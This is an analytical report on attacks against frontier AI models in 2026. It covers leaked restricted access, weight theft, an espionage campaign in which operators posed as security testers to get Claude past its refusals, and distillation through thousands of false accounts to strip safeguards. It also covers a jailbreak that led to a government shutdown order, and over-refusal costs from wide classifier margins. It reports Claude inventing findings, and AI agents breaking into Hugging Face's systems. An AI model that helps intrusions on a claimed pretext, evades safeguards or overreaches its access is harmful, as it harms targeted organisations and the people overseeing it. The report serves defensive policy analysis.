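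Some of these measures address the kind of access that Bloomberg reported in April. OpenAI forbids members to resell access, share it with third parties or build it into products for their own customers. A hardware key makes a stolen password much less useful, and the network rule can block someone who connects from elsewhere. Neither stops an approved employee from using the model on a system they have no permission to test, or from letting a friend use it at their computer. OpenAI also approves each organisation as a whole, so it relies partly on the organisation's administrator to judge which employees may use the model.

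Restricting only some of a model's abilities also gives attackers a second way to reach them. Nobody could try to jailbreak Mythos Preview without first getting access to it, whereas any Astra customer can try to jailbreak the public version. Anthropic now takes the same approach. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, and Fable's safeguards block or limit what it does in risky areas. To keep the dangerous abilities from unapproved users, a company must both stop jailbreaks of the public version and prevent leaks from the restricted one.

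Monitoring may be weaker for some of the people with the most access. As with Fable, Anthropic will store no Mythos 5.2 data from some approved security customers until its new monitoring programme is ready, because of an existing agreement with them. This is reasonable, since the data could include a list of a bank's unrepaired flaws, which would be valuable to a thief.

### The cost of a long list and of a short one

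Lindner said the April leak "was bound to happen". As he understood it, only about 40 companies were on the list, but thousands of people at those companies probably had access. He expected each addition to make a leak more likely.

A rough calculation supports him. Suppose that 50 organisations each give 100 people access, and that each person has a one in 10,000 chance of leaking that access in a given year, through malice or carelessness. The chance of at least one leak that year is 1 − 0.9999^5,000, or about 39%. With 200 organisations, roughly the size of Glasswing after June, it rises to about 86%. These inputs are invented, and the risks are not independent, because colleagues share managers and security systems. But giving enough people access makes a leak likely, even if each of them is very trustworthy.

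People who are not on the list also have access. AI companies commonly hire contractors to test their models, and each cloud service that offers a model needs staff to run it. If the group got in through a contractor's access, as its account suggests, choosing Glasswing members more carefully would not have prevented the leak.

A short list leaves out people who need the tools. Anthropic expects that "hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers, and maintainers" will probably need the most advanced cyber abilities available, and by June it had admitted about 200 organisations. Those left out still benefit when a member repairs software they also use, but a company with its own private code has to look for flaws in it with weaker tools. The same large firms may also get access from more than one developer. Cisco and Palo Alto Networks were launch partners in Glasswing and early users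 of OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber, and Mozilla has used both developers' models.

Defenders who rely on less restricted programmes have complained too. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many of them met high refusal rates across the leading models. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that some security researchers believe the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the guardrails removed. The size of this disadvantage depends on how far those models lag behind the restricted ones. But attackers who use open-weight models avoid the approval process and the refusals that honest researchers may still meet after approval.

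The right length for the list also changes with time. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and warned that these companies could release them without safeguards against misuse. If that is right, a restriction only delays attackers' access to such abilities, and the delay is useful only if defenders repair their software before it ends. A leak also does less damage late in that period, when attackers are about to get similar abilities anyway. Both are reasons to start with a short list and lengthen it quickly.

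Anthropic and OpenAI have both widened access, although a US government order interrupted access to Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, in June. Anthropic now lets security teams and life scientists apply through verification programmes. OpenAI says Daybreak includes "thousands" of security professionals, and it has announced a $1 billion programme that will subsidise access for government agencies and essential services with limited resources. As more people gain access, the companies will know less about each of them.

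### If someone steals the weights

The forum group used a model that ran on servers outside its control, so either Anthropic or the vendor could cut off the access once one of them identified it. But someone who copied the weights would have as much control over the model as someone who downloads an open-weight model, and the developer could not take the copy back. Running a model of this size requires expensive hardware and skilled engineers, so the most likely thieves are states and well-funded criminal groups.

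SecurityWeek pointed out in 2024 that a skilled intruder could copy a model's weights and leave the original file unchanged. The developer might not notice, so it can't be certain that its weights haven't been stolen.

In the same year, RAND, an American research institute, published *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report on what it would take to prevent such thefts. The security firm Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the report, summarises it on a page with the same title. The report identifies 38 distinct ways to attack a developer and proposes five security levels, SL1 to SL5, for defending against increasingly capable attackers. According to *Security*, a talk published by FAR.AI, a developer at SL1 can at best fend off amateurs, SL3 concerns cybercrime groups and insiders, and SL5 is for a developer that a state has made a priority target.

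The April incident is little evidence of where Anthropic stood on this scale, because the group reportedly gained use of the model, not a copy of its weights. It does show why insiders belong on the scale, because a person with legitimate access is already past many of the defences an outside attacker would have to defeat.

More hosts can also mean more copies of a model's weights. A cloud company that runs the model in its own data centres needs the weights there, so the developer depends on that company's security as well as its own. The speaker in *Security* adds that researchers at AI companies sometimes still keep weights on their work machines and laptops, but expects companies to increasingly confine weights to data centres.

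Even if a model's weights were perfectly protected, someone could still steal the methods and know-how behind it. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the earlier work to these insights and identifies 44 ways to obtain them. An employee can give some of these insights away in a short conversation or by letting a visitor see a screen. A competitor or foreign state that learned enough could build a comparable model faster, and the original developer's limits would not apply to it.

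Developers have published little that would let outsiders judge their protection against theft. According to *Security*, their current levels are "not publicly stated anywhere", and the speaker could only estimate them. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it had expanded the testing of its safeguards and security controls to suit a model as capable as Astra. In September it described the stronger isolation, network controls and monitoring it had introduced for its training systems after its own AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Those measures may also make it harder to steal model weights. But OpenAI did not say which kinds of thief they should stop, and a customer or government can't work that out from a list of controls.

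## Users who hide who they are: espionage and copying through false accounts

A spy or a competitor can benefit from a hosted model without stealing its weights, by getting an account and lying about who they are or what they want. Anthropic has reported that hackers did this in a campaign to break into other organisations' networks, and that Chinese AI companies did it to copy Claude on a large scale.

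### The espionage campaign of September 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

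The group used Claude Code, a version of Claude that can run programs and carry out long tasks. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, while Claude looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them and sorted the stolen data. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work, based on the volume and pace of the requests, which reached several operations per second. That pace is good evidence that software was sending the requests, but weaker evidence for any particular percentage, because an operator who spends ten minutes deciding what to attack may contribute more than a thousand automated requests do.

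Anthropic trains Claude to refuse this kind of work, but the operators told it they worked for security firms and were testing defences. Claude could not tell from the conversation whether the networks' owners had agreed to the tests.

Anthropic eventually detected the group from the length and intensity of its activity. Over the next ten days, it banned accounts as it identified them, warned affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It later improved its classifiers for cyberattacks and began building systems to detect automated attacks earlier.

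The bans ended the group's use of those accounts but could not undo the break-ins. Anthropic found signs that the group had given other teams access to some victims' networks, and those teams could continue without Claude.

Claude's mistakes also hindered the group. It exaggerated findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results. A developer can't count on these mistakes as a safeguard, because it is trying to make its models more accurate.

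### Doubts about the evidence

Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that the report contained no indicators of compromise, according to CyberScoop. These are traces, such as an attacking computer's address, that let others recognise the same attacker. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* explains that without these traces, other organisations could not tell whether they had been victims too.

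Other critics doubted that Claude had done so much alone. heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* quotes the researcher Daniel Card, who called the report "a marketing stunt". It also quotes Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, who did not believe the attackers could get more out of the models than everyone else. *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks* summarises a wider view among independent researchers at the time that AI agents could not yet complete multi-step tasks without human input. China's Foreign Ministry said China does not support hacking.

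The doubts about what agents can do have become less convincing since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in 2026. The complaint about evidence is still valid, because outsiders cannot check the attribution to China, the number of victims or the 80 to 90% figure.

Those details matter little to whether a false identity can defeat a safety limit. Even if people did half of the work and the group had no connection to any government, forbidden users would still have got Claude to help them break into several organisations. Anthropic had an interest in advertising its model's abilities, but it also had to admit that its safeguards had failed.

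### Copying a model through thousands of accounts

Distillation means training an AI model on another model's answers so that it acquires some of that model's ability. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Most leading companies forbid others from distilling their models (Liu, 2026, *Are China’s ‘AI tigers’ cheating?*).

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of copying Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). The accounts had exchanged more than 16 million requests and answers with the model. In September, Anthropic extended the accusation to seven companies (*Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, 2026).

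| Company | Exchanges claimed in February 2026 | Exchanges claimed in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | – | Over 3.4 million in 17 days |
| Xiaomi | – | Over 400,000 in 20 days |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No figure |
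| SenseTime | – | No figure |

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. The accused companies mostly used proxy services, which resell access and pass their customers' requests through accounts that appear to be elsewhere. Anthropic found one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the requests used for copying with requests from unrelated customers.

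Some people used Claude without knowing it. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and passed the answers back. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. One of its customers, probably connected to the Chinese military, was analysing camera footage of a single person and believed that Moonshot's own model, Kimi, was doing the work. This customer had not lied to Anthropic, which could have verified the name on the account and still not have known that the customer existed.

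Other American developers have made similar accusations. OpenAI told a US House committee in February 2026 that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on the abilities of American models, Liu reports. Google described an attack of 100,000 queries on Gemini, according to Lawfare. Alibaba's accounts sent Claude up to 3 million requests in a day, if Anthropic's figures are right.

### The companies' replies and the US government's advisory

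DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared in February. In June, after Anthropic accused it in a letter, Alibaba did not answer a request for comment from the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. The Chinese Embassy in Washington called similar White House claims "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*.

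*Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), a Global Times article, quotes Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at SenseTime, who saw the accusation as an attempt to hold back Chinese competitors and pointed out that the whole industry uses distillation. Anthropic agrees that the method is common but objects to the false accounts and the lack of permission, which Tian's point doesn't address. In September Anthropic added SenseTime to its list, saying that the company had bought records of other people's conversations with Claude.

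Anthropic says it traced the February campaigns through network addresses, technical details of the requests and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same activity. Some details matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot employees. This could be strong evidence, but Anthropic holds the records, and no independent researcher appears to have examined them.

The closest thing to an outside check on Anthropic's findings comes from the US government. In a joint advisory on 8 September 2026, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA accused six companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models since 2024, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). Five of the six are also on Anthropic's list. The advisory adds StepFun and omits Xiaomi and SenseTime, which suggests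 that the agencies did not simply repeat Anthropic's findings. But Anthropic gives the authorities technical data about these campaigns, so the two lists may be partly based on the same evidence.

Neither list establishes how much the copying helped. The agencies wrote that distillation forms "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy, CyberScoop reports. But EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures do not measure how much China's AI sector relies on it. A count of exchanges measures how much material a company collected, but not how much it learned from that material. Anthropic has a stake in the answer because it supports restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. It argues that these restrictions look less effective than they are if people mistake copied ability for Chinese innovation.

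### Why copied ability can arrive without the limits

A company that wants to copy a model first chooses a set of requests. It sends them to the stronger model, called the teacher, and saves the answers. It then trains its own model, the student, to make those answers more likely. In the simplest version, training adjusts the student's weights, θ, to reduce

L(θ) = −Σ log p_θ(y_i | x_i)

Here x_i is a request, y_i is the teacher's answer to it, and p_θ(y_i | x_i) is the probability that the student gives that answer. The sum covers only the requests and answers that the company collected and kept.

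Suppose a company collects Claude's answers to a million programming questions. Claude would have reason to refuse at most a few of the questions, so training on the answers would barely reward the student model for refusing anything. The company would also have a good reason to delete those few refusals, because they don't help the student learn programming.

A company that copies Claude through false accounts does not have the examples used to train Claude to refuse harmful requests. Its copy also runs without the developer's classifiers, monitoring and account bans, as a model does when someone downloads its weights.

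But the student's new abilities may extend well beyond programming. Anthropic found in its own experiments that distillation from a leading model can help a student acquire dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the copied conversations contain little about those subjects. This is plausible because careful reasoning learned from software problems can be applied to many others. A student could therefore become better at a dangerous task without seeing Claude decline it.

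Anthropic wrote in February that copied models were "unlikely to retain" its safeguards, and in September that the safeguards "do not transfer". The February wording is more accurate. A copied model can learn some refusals if the company training it leaves them in the training data, and that company can add its own safeguards.

A company that copies a model may also want different limits. Anthropic believes that DeepSeek used Claude to write acceptable alternatives to politically sensitive answers, probably to train its own models to avoid subjects that China censors. In an April 2026 memo, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios warned that distillation can remove protections meant to keep answers "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking", according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The company that trains the copy decides which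 limits it gets, but if it publishes the weights, as several of the accused firms do, others can change those limits.

### Enforcement through identity, location and records

A regional ban stops people who make no effort to hide where they are. To get around it, a user needs only a connection that appears to come from a permitted country. Anthropic reports that a Russian team got around its ban this way and used Claude to develop software for attack drones.

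The ban also affects people with harmless purposes. Eight of the nine accounts that Anthropic linked to the Russian team had done only ordinary freelance work. When the company reviewed 30 days of use connected to institutions of hostile states, it found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science.

Identity checks are harder for a dishonest user to get past than a regional ban. Anthropic can now require one when an account shows signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail. But proxy services open accounts with false identities and stolen payment cards, and use stolen API keys, the codes that identify a customer's software. In one criminal case, a thief used a victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Anthropic also had no way to confirm its users' nationality when a US order made that necessary in June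 2026.

To detect copying, Anthropic looks for patterns such as tens of thousands of similar requests from hundreds of coordinated accounts. It also tries to trace suspicious accounts to the organisation behind them so that it can close them all at once.

Some customers, however, have agreements under which Anthropic keeps no records, and the company says researchers linked to hostile states have abused these agreements. After reviewing cases of possible biological misuse, it concluded that it can safely offer its most advanced biological abilities only to approved users, and only if it has information about their institutions and retains some data.

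Retaining user data also reduces the privacy of honest customers. Anthropic's September report describes users' unfinished weapons designs, their private briefings and the questions they asked after a failed rocket test. That information can help governments, but Anthropic could report it only because it can examine what people type, and honest customers' business plans and personal details pass through the same systems. The forwarded requests contained names, email addresses and company data from people who had never agreed to deal with Anthropic.

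Even an accurate detector will flag many honest users when fraud is rare. Suppose a company has 10 million accounts, of which 1,000 are fraudulent, and its detector catches 99% of the fraudulent accounts and wrongly flags 0.1% of the honest ones. It will flag 990 fraudulent accounts and about 10,000 honest ones. Asking flagged users for identification is much fairer than banning them, since most of the honest ones can clear themselves. But some will have no suitable document, and others will prefer to leave.

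Some measures against copying make the product slightly worse for everyone. Claude now summarises its reasoning instead of showing it in full, which makes saved conversations less useful for training a copy. Honest programmers trying to find out why the model made a mistake also see only the summary.

### What detection achieved

Anthropic's bans stopped particular accounts, and in the espionage case they may have protected organisations that the group had not yet broken into. The company also caught MiniMax's first campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. Anthropic has seen no attempt to copy Claude Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which it offers only to approved users. This counts in favour of restricted release, although outsiders reached Mythos Preview through a contractor's access, and Anthropic might have missed a careful attempt at copying.

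The best evidence that safeguards can discourage a determined user comes from Zhipu's attempt to copy the cyber abilities of Claude Fable. Zhipu found that Anthropic's safeguards spoiled the results, and it gave up on Fable. Its employees then turned to Claude Opus 4.6, an older Anthropic model, and to another American company's best model, because they judged the safeguards on both to be weaker.

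Bans can also make copying more expensive, especially if they come quickly. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign sent nearly 3 million requests a day through about 3,500 accounts. Suppose each new fraudulent account costs $5, a figure invented for illustration that excludes the price of using the model. If accounts last ten days, the operator must replace 350 a day, for $1,750. If Anthropic closes each one after an hour, the operator needs 84,000 a day, for $420,000. Slow bans would therefore hardly matter to a large company. When Anthropic closed a group of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second group that was already available.

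The totals show little sign that copying became harder after February. Anthropic attributed 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek in the first disclosure, and 12.1 million from two weeks of July. Anthropic may have become better at spotting them, in which case the true increase was smaller. Either way, its countermeasures had not stopped DeepSeek, which it had publicly named five months earlier.

Cooperation between developers might do more, because a company that loses its accounts with one developer can go to another. According to ASIS International, Kratsios promised in his memo that the government would share information about copying campaigns and help companies coordinate against them. Lawfare found these commitments underwhelming.

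Late detection helps more against copying than against espionage. A company that wants 100 million answers and loses access after 50 million has a smaller training set, and perhaps a weaker model. A spy who has already stolen a victim's database loses little when the developer closes the account.

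## The US order that took Claude Fable 5 offline

In June 2026 the US government barred all foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's models. Anthropic received the order on a Friday evening and had no quick way to tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone.

### From release to return

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has extra safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 was available only to members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for selected organisations. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how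 to exploit one. US officials learned of Amazon's report of the bypass.

Before it used the law, the government tried to persuade Anthropic to pause or withdraw Fable, but the company kept the model on sale. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that an official told Axios the administration had asked Anthropic to pause the release. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, cites a Politico report that the administration also asked the company to withdraw Fable voluntarily.

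At 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter that barred foreign nationals inside or outside the United States from using either model. The order covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Within hours, the company disabled both models for all customers.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations, more than 100 companies and federal agencies by Bove's count. Fable 5 stayed offline, although it had more safeguards. The government may have cared more about knowing who the users were than about the safeguards, since anyone could subscribe to Fable 5. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day with a new classifier.

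### The legal basis

The letter, which Bloomberg published on 16 June, was formally a licence requirement rather than a ban. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies it as an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses to tell a single company that it now needs a licence to export something. BIS can send these letters without the public consultation that a new rule normally requires, and it has used them to block sales of advanced chips to China (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Anthropic could apply for licences, but it risked criminal and civil penalties if it gave a foreign national access without one. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* adds that the requirement would last until BIS replaced or withdrew the letter.

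Commerce cited two provisions. The first, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), is part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The second, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, lets BIS require a licence when an item might reach foreign military intelligence. According to Harvard Law Review, the second is an odd choice because it covers a defined group of countries, including China and Russia, while the order applied to foreign nationals from every country. Commerce also did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

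Using a hosted model may not count as an export at all. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States legally counts as exporting it to that person's home country. An Anthropic engineer who works directly with the model's weights probably receives technology, but a customer only sends a prompt and gets an answer. BIS has said that potential access to technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

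Commerce could reply that foreign companies copy models by collecting their answers, so access amounts to a slow release of the technology. The *Review* compares this to compiled software, the version of a program that a computer runs. The rule on deemed exports excludes compiled software, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously work back from it to the original code. Rozenshtein suggests a better argument for the government, that some of a model's answers, such as help with a cyberattack, may themselves be controlled technology. But that would justify limiting certain answers more easily than banning the whole model. He also notes that the House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that existing law does not clearly cover it.

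The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June, a week before the government lifted it. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as the first known use of export controls against a particular advanced AI model, so the challenge had no direct precedent.

### Why a rule about foreigners shut out everyone

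Anthropic said that the order took effect immediately and that the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". A website can use a network connection to estimate a user's location, but not to determine their citizenship. ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, makes the same distinction and concludes that a cloud service would have to know the identity of every user.

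Even a passport check would have misclassified most lawful permanent residents, who hold foreign passports but do not count as foreign under export law. Anthropic would have needed their residence papers too. Checking users would also have taken time. The company described Fable 5 as a model deployed to "hundreds of millions of people". If 200 million people had to prove their status and Anthropic could check a million a day, checking them all would take 200 days.

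Business customers made the problem harder. Greenberg Traurig warns that the order could also cover people who used the models indirectly, through a company's internal tools or automated agents. Anthropic might know that an American bank was its customer without knowing which of the bank's programmers were foreign.

The developer could perhaps have kept serving a few organisations that could vouch for their staff, an arrangement similar to the one the government approved for Mythos 5 two weeks later. But on the first evening, with penalties for any error, a complete shutdown was the surest way to comply. American citizens therefore lost access to a model that the order allowed them to use. People who defend computer networks also lost access, and more than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter asking the Commerce Department to lift the restrictions.

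### How Fable 5's classifiers work

The dispute was about classifiers that Anthropic had built for Fable 5. When a classifier flags a request, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, answers instead, and Anthropic tells the user. People who reach Fable through their own software may get only a refusal unless they have set up this fallback, according to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*.

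Shortly after the model returned, Anthropic published the four categories that its cybersecurity classifiers are trained to tell apart.

| Category | Examples | What Anthropic intends |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware; sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Simulated attacks to test a client's defences; writing exploits | Block until it can better confirm who is asking |
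| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large share |
| Benign use | Debugging; installing security updates; analysing logs | Allow, apart from errors |

A classifier cannot sort every request correctly, so Anthropic makes it block some requests that are probably harmless, which the company calls a safety margin. With a wide margin, the classifier allows only requests that look clearly safe. Anthropic made the margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

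Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of a million requests are harmful. With a narrow margin, the classifier catches 90 of them and wrongly blocks 1% of the harmless requests, or about 10,000. With a wide margin, it catches 99 and wrongly blocks 5%, or about 50,000. The wide margin therefore blocks about 4,400 more harmless requests for each additional harmful one it stops. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a single request could do if it got through.

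At launch, Anthropic said the safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions. The testing firm Artificial Analysis recorded a fallback on roughly 8% of the tasks in its index. The two figures are compatible because demanding test tasks differ from ordinary use. Both may include requests that Anthropic meant to block, so neither is a false-alarm rate. The classifiers also cover biology, chemistry and attempts to copy the model, and at launch Fable passed most biology and chemistry questions to Opus.

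The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks. Many jailbreaks unlock only one narrow behaviour, and if the margin is wide, that behaviour may be a harmless one that the classifier blocked as a precaution. Anthropic says this was true of Amazon's bypass, which it describes as unlocking "routine defensive cybersecurity work".

That description fits the vulnerabilities better than the exploit. Anthropic itself classifies writing exploits as a high-risk use that Fable 5 should block. The company can still argue that this exploit was trivial, and its tests support that, but the classifier let through a type of request it was supposed to stop.

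### The repair and its cost

Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier, which it reports blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. In the remaining cases, the company says, the answer may contain some information but not enough detail to help an attacker. Like OpenAI's re-run of GAO's prompts, this test covers only a known method, so it doesn't show whether the classifier would stop an attacker who tries something else.

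The repair also affected honest users. Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but did not publish how much more often. By September it had released Fable 5.1, a more capable model with a wider safety margin. Anthropic claims that this model produces fewer false positives than Fable 5 did at launch. A wider margin can coexist with fewer false positives if the newer classifier is better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. But Anthropic defines a false positive as a use "the classifier is not intended to block", so the comparison may leave out borderline work that it blocks on purpose.

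The best outside evidence on the restored Fable 5 comes from a July test by Timm and colleagues at FAR.AI, who ran 1,500 attacks built from publicly documented techniques and found no universal jailbreak. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) puts the cost of finding one at more than $14,200. The test is good evidence that the safeguards resist familiar attacks, but it can't show how much the new classifier contributed, because FAR.AI had not run the same test before the shutdown.

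### What weaker models could do

Anthropic also gave other models the tasks from Amazon's report. It found that many less capable models, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's open-weight Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tried on the exploit could reproduce the demonstration, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models.

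If this is right, the bypass gave an attacker almost no extra help. But Anthropic was testing a claim that the return of its best product depended on. It did not publish the prompts or the number of attempts each model needed. Both matter because finding a flaw in a large program is much harder than finding it once someone has pointed to the right page of code.

According to Anthropic, researchers at the government's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the safeguards from before and after the repair and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong", meaning hard to defeat. Anthropic does not claim that CAISI repeated the comparison with weaker models or checked the 99% figure, and CAISI's verdict is public only through Anthropic. But CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which issued the order, so a favourable verdict on the original safeguards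 makes the government's case harder to defend.

Anthropic's fix, a new classifier, seems to have made little difference to what a user could obtain with the exact requests in Amazon's report. Fable 5 now passes the blocked requests to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic says can find the same vulnerabilities. The classifier may still be worth having, because it could stop a related request that only Fable 5 could answer.

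### The government's concern and Anthropic's objection

The government cited national security and the fear that hostile actors could jailbreak the models, but it has published little else about its reasons. The fullest account comes from David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, as summarised by Rozenshtein. Sacks said that a "highly credible trusted partner" of both the government and Anthropic had demonstrated the jailbreak, that it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon", and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. In his account, the order was a last resort against a company that put its product ahead of safety.

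Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. The demonstration the company had reviewed showed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities.

Nobody outside the dispute has enough evidence to settle how serious the bypass was. Two weeks after the order, *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, called the severity contested. Neither Sacks nor the administration has released anything to support the phrase "cyber weapon", while Anthropic has at least named the models it says can do the same. This favours Anthropic's account only slightly, because the government may have evidence it can't release.

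The government also had reasons for caution apart from Amazon's report. Anthropic considered the model's hacking skills too dangerous for general release without strong safeguards. Before the launch, the UK AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak in a few hours that worked for single questions about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. After about two days it had extended the jailbreak to tasks with several steps, though not to long, complete attacks, SC Media reports. The institute warned that these results were interim and that the time it took did not measure how robust the safeguards were. Still, an official who saw the results alongside Amazon's report could reasonably worry that a patient attacker would find more.

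Anthropic mainly objected that a standard of recalling every model with a narrow jailbreak would "essentially halt all new model deployments" by every leading developer. The company suspects that no developer can currently make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks, and it had written on launch day that completely preventing universal jailbreaks is probably impossible. It aims to make them slow and expensive enough to find that its monitoring can catch an attacker before the damage spreads.

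CNAS gives a technical reason to believe this. A model or classifier learns to distinguish allowed requests from forbidden ones using a finite set of examples. More and better examples make it more accurate, but people can phrase requests in endless ways, and it will misclassify some of them.

So the objection is sound against a rule that any bypass, however small, justifies a recall. It is weaker against the rule Sacks described, under which the government acts when a bypass is dangerous and the developer won't fix it. It is also fair to complain that Commerce never published the standard it was applying. The industry did not stop releasing models afterwards, although Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* reports that OpenAI staggered the launch of its GPT-5.6 models, apparently because of the order.

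Anthropic accepts that a government should be able to block an unsafe model, but wants a process set out in law and based on technical facts. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) argues that the United States has neither a trusted process for judging such risks nor proportionate remedies. CNAS lists milder steps officials could take, such as requiring a repair or limiting access to users with a verified identity. Limiting access in this way would have been hard in June for the same reason that the nationality rule was hard to carry out.

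### A scale for jailbreaks

Part of the trouble was that the two sides had no common measure of how bad a jailbreak is. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic proposed one, which it was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing members. It scores a jailbreak on four questions:

- **Capability gain:** how far does it take an attacker beyond the tools that already exist?
- **Breadth:** for how many different kinds of attack does it work?
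- **Ease of weaponisation:** how much effort does it take to turn it into a working attack?
- **Discoverability:** how easily can an attacker get hold of it?

In the July draft, a jailbreak's scores add up to a level from 0 to 4, and each level is several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers may raise the level if they think the scores understate the danger, but may not lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak gets level 0.

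Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover Log4Shell before anyone knew about it would have scored high, but the same jailbreak would get level 0 today because every security scanner already detects the flaw.

If Anthropic is right that weaker models could do everything Amazon's bypass unlocked, the bypass would presumably also get level 0. It would score far higher on Sacks's account. The two sides disagreed about what other models can do, so the scale can't settle the June dispute unless someone decides that question. A company that rates jailbreaks of its own model has an interest in a low score. CNAS suggests that CAISI and the National Security Agency do this work instead, by reproducing each reported jailbreak and testing it on models from across the industry.

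The scale also measures only the danger that one model adds, not how dangerous the ability itself is. As open-weight models improve, the score of a jailbreak that now rates high will fall towards zero, even though an attacker could do just as much damage with what it unlocks. Measuring added danger makes sense when deciding whether to withdraw a particular model, because withdrawing it would achieve little if ten others had the same ability.

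In November the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, published version 1.0 of a Jailbreak Rating Framework. It keeps essentially the same four questions, scores each from 0 to 3, and again gives capability gain the most weight, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*. The forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework before then. The detailed draft covers only cyberattacks, and almost half a year after the order, the industry has no scale in regular use.

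### What one letter could and could not remove

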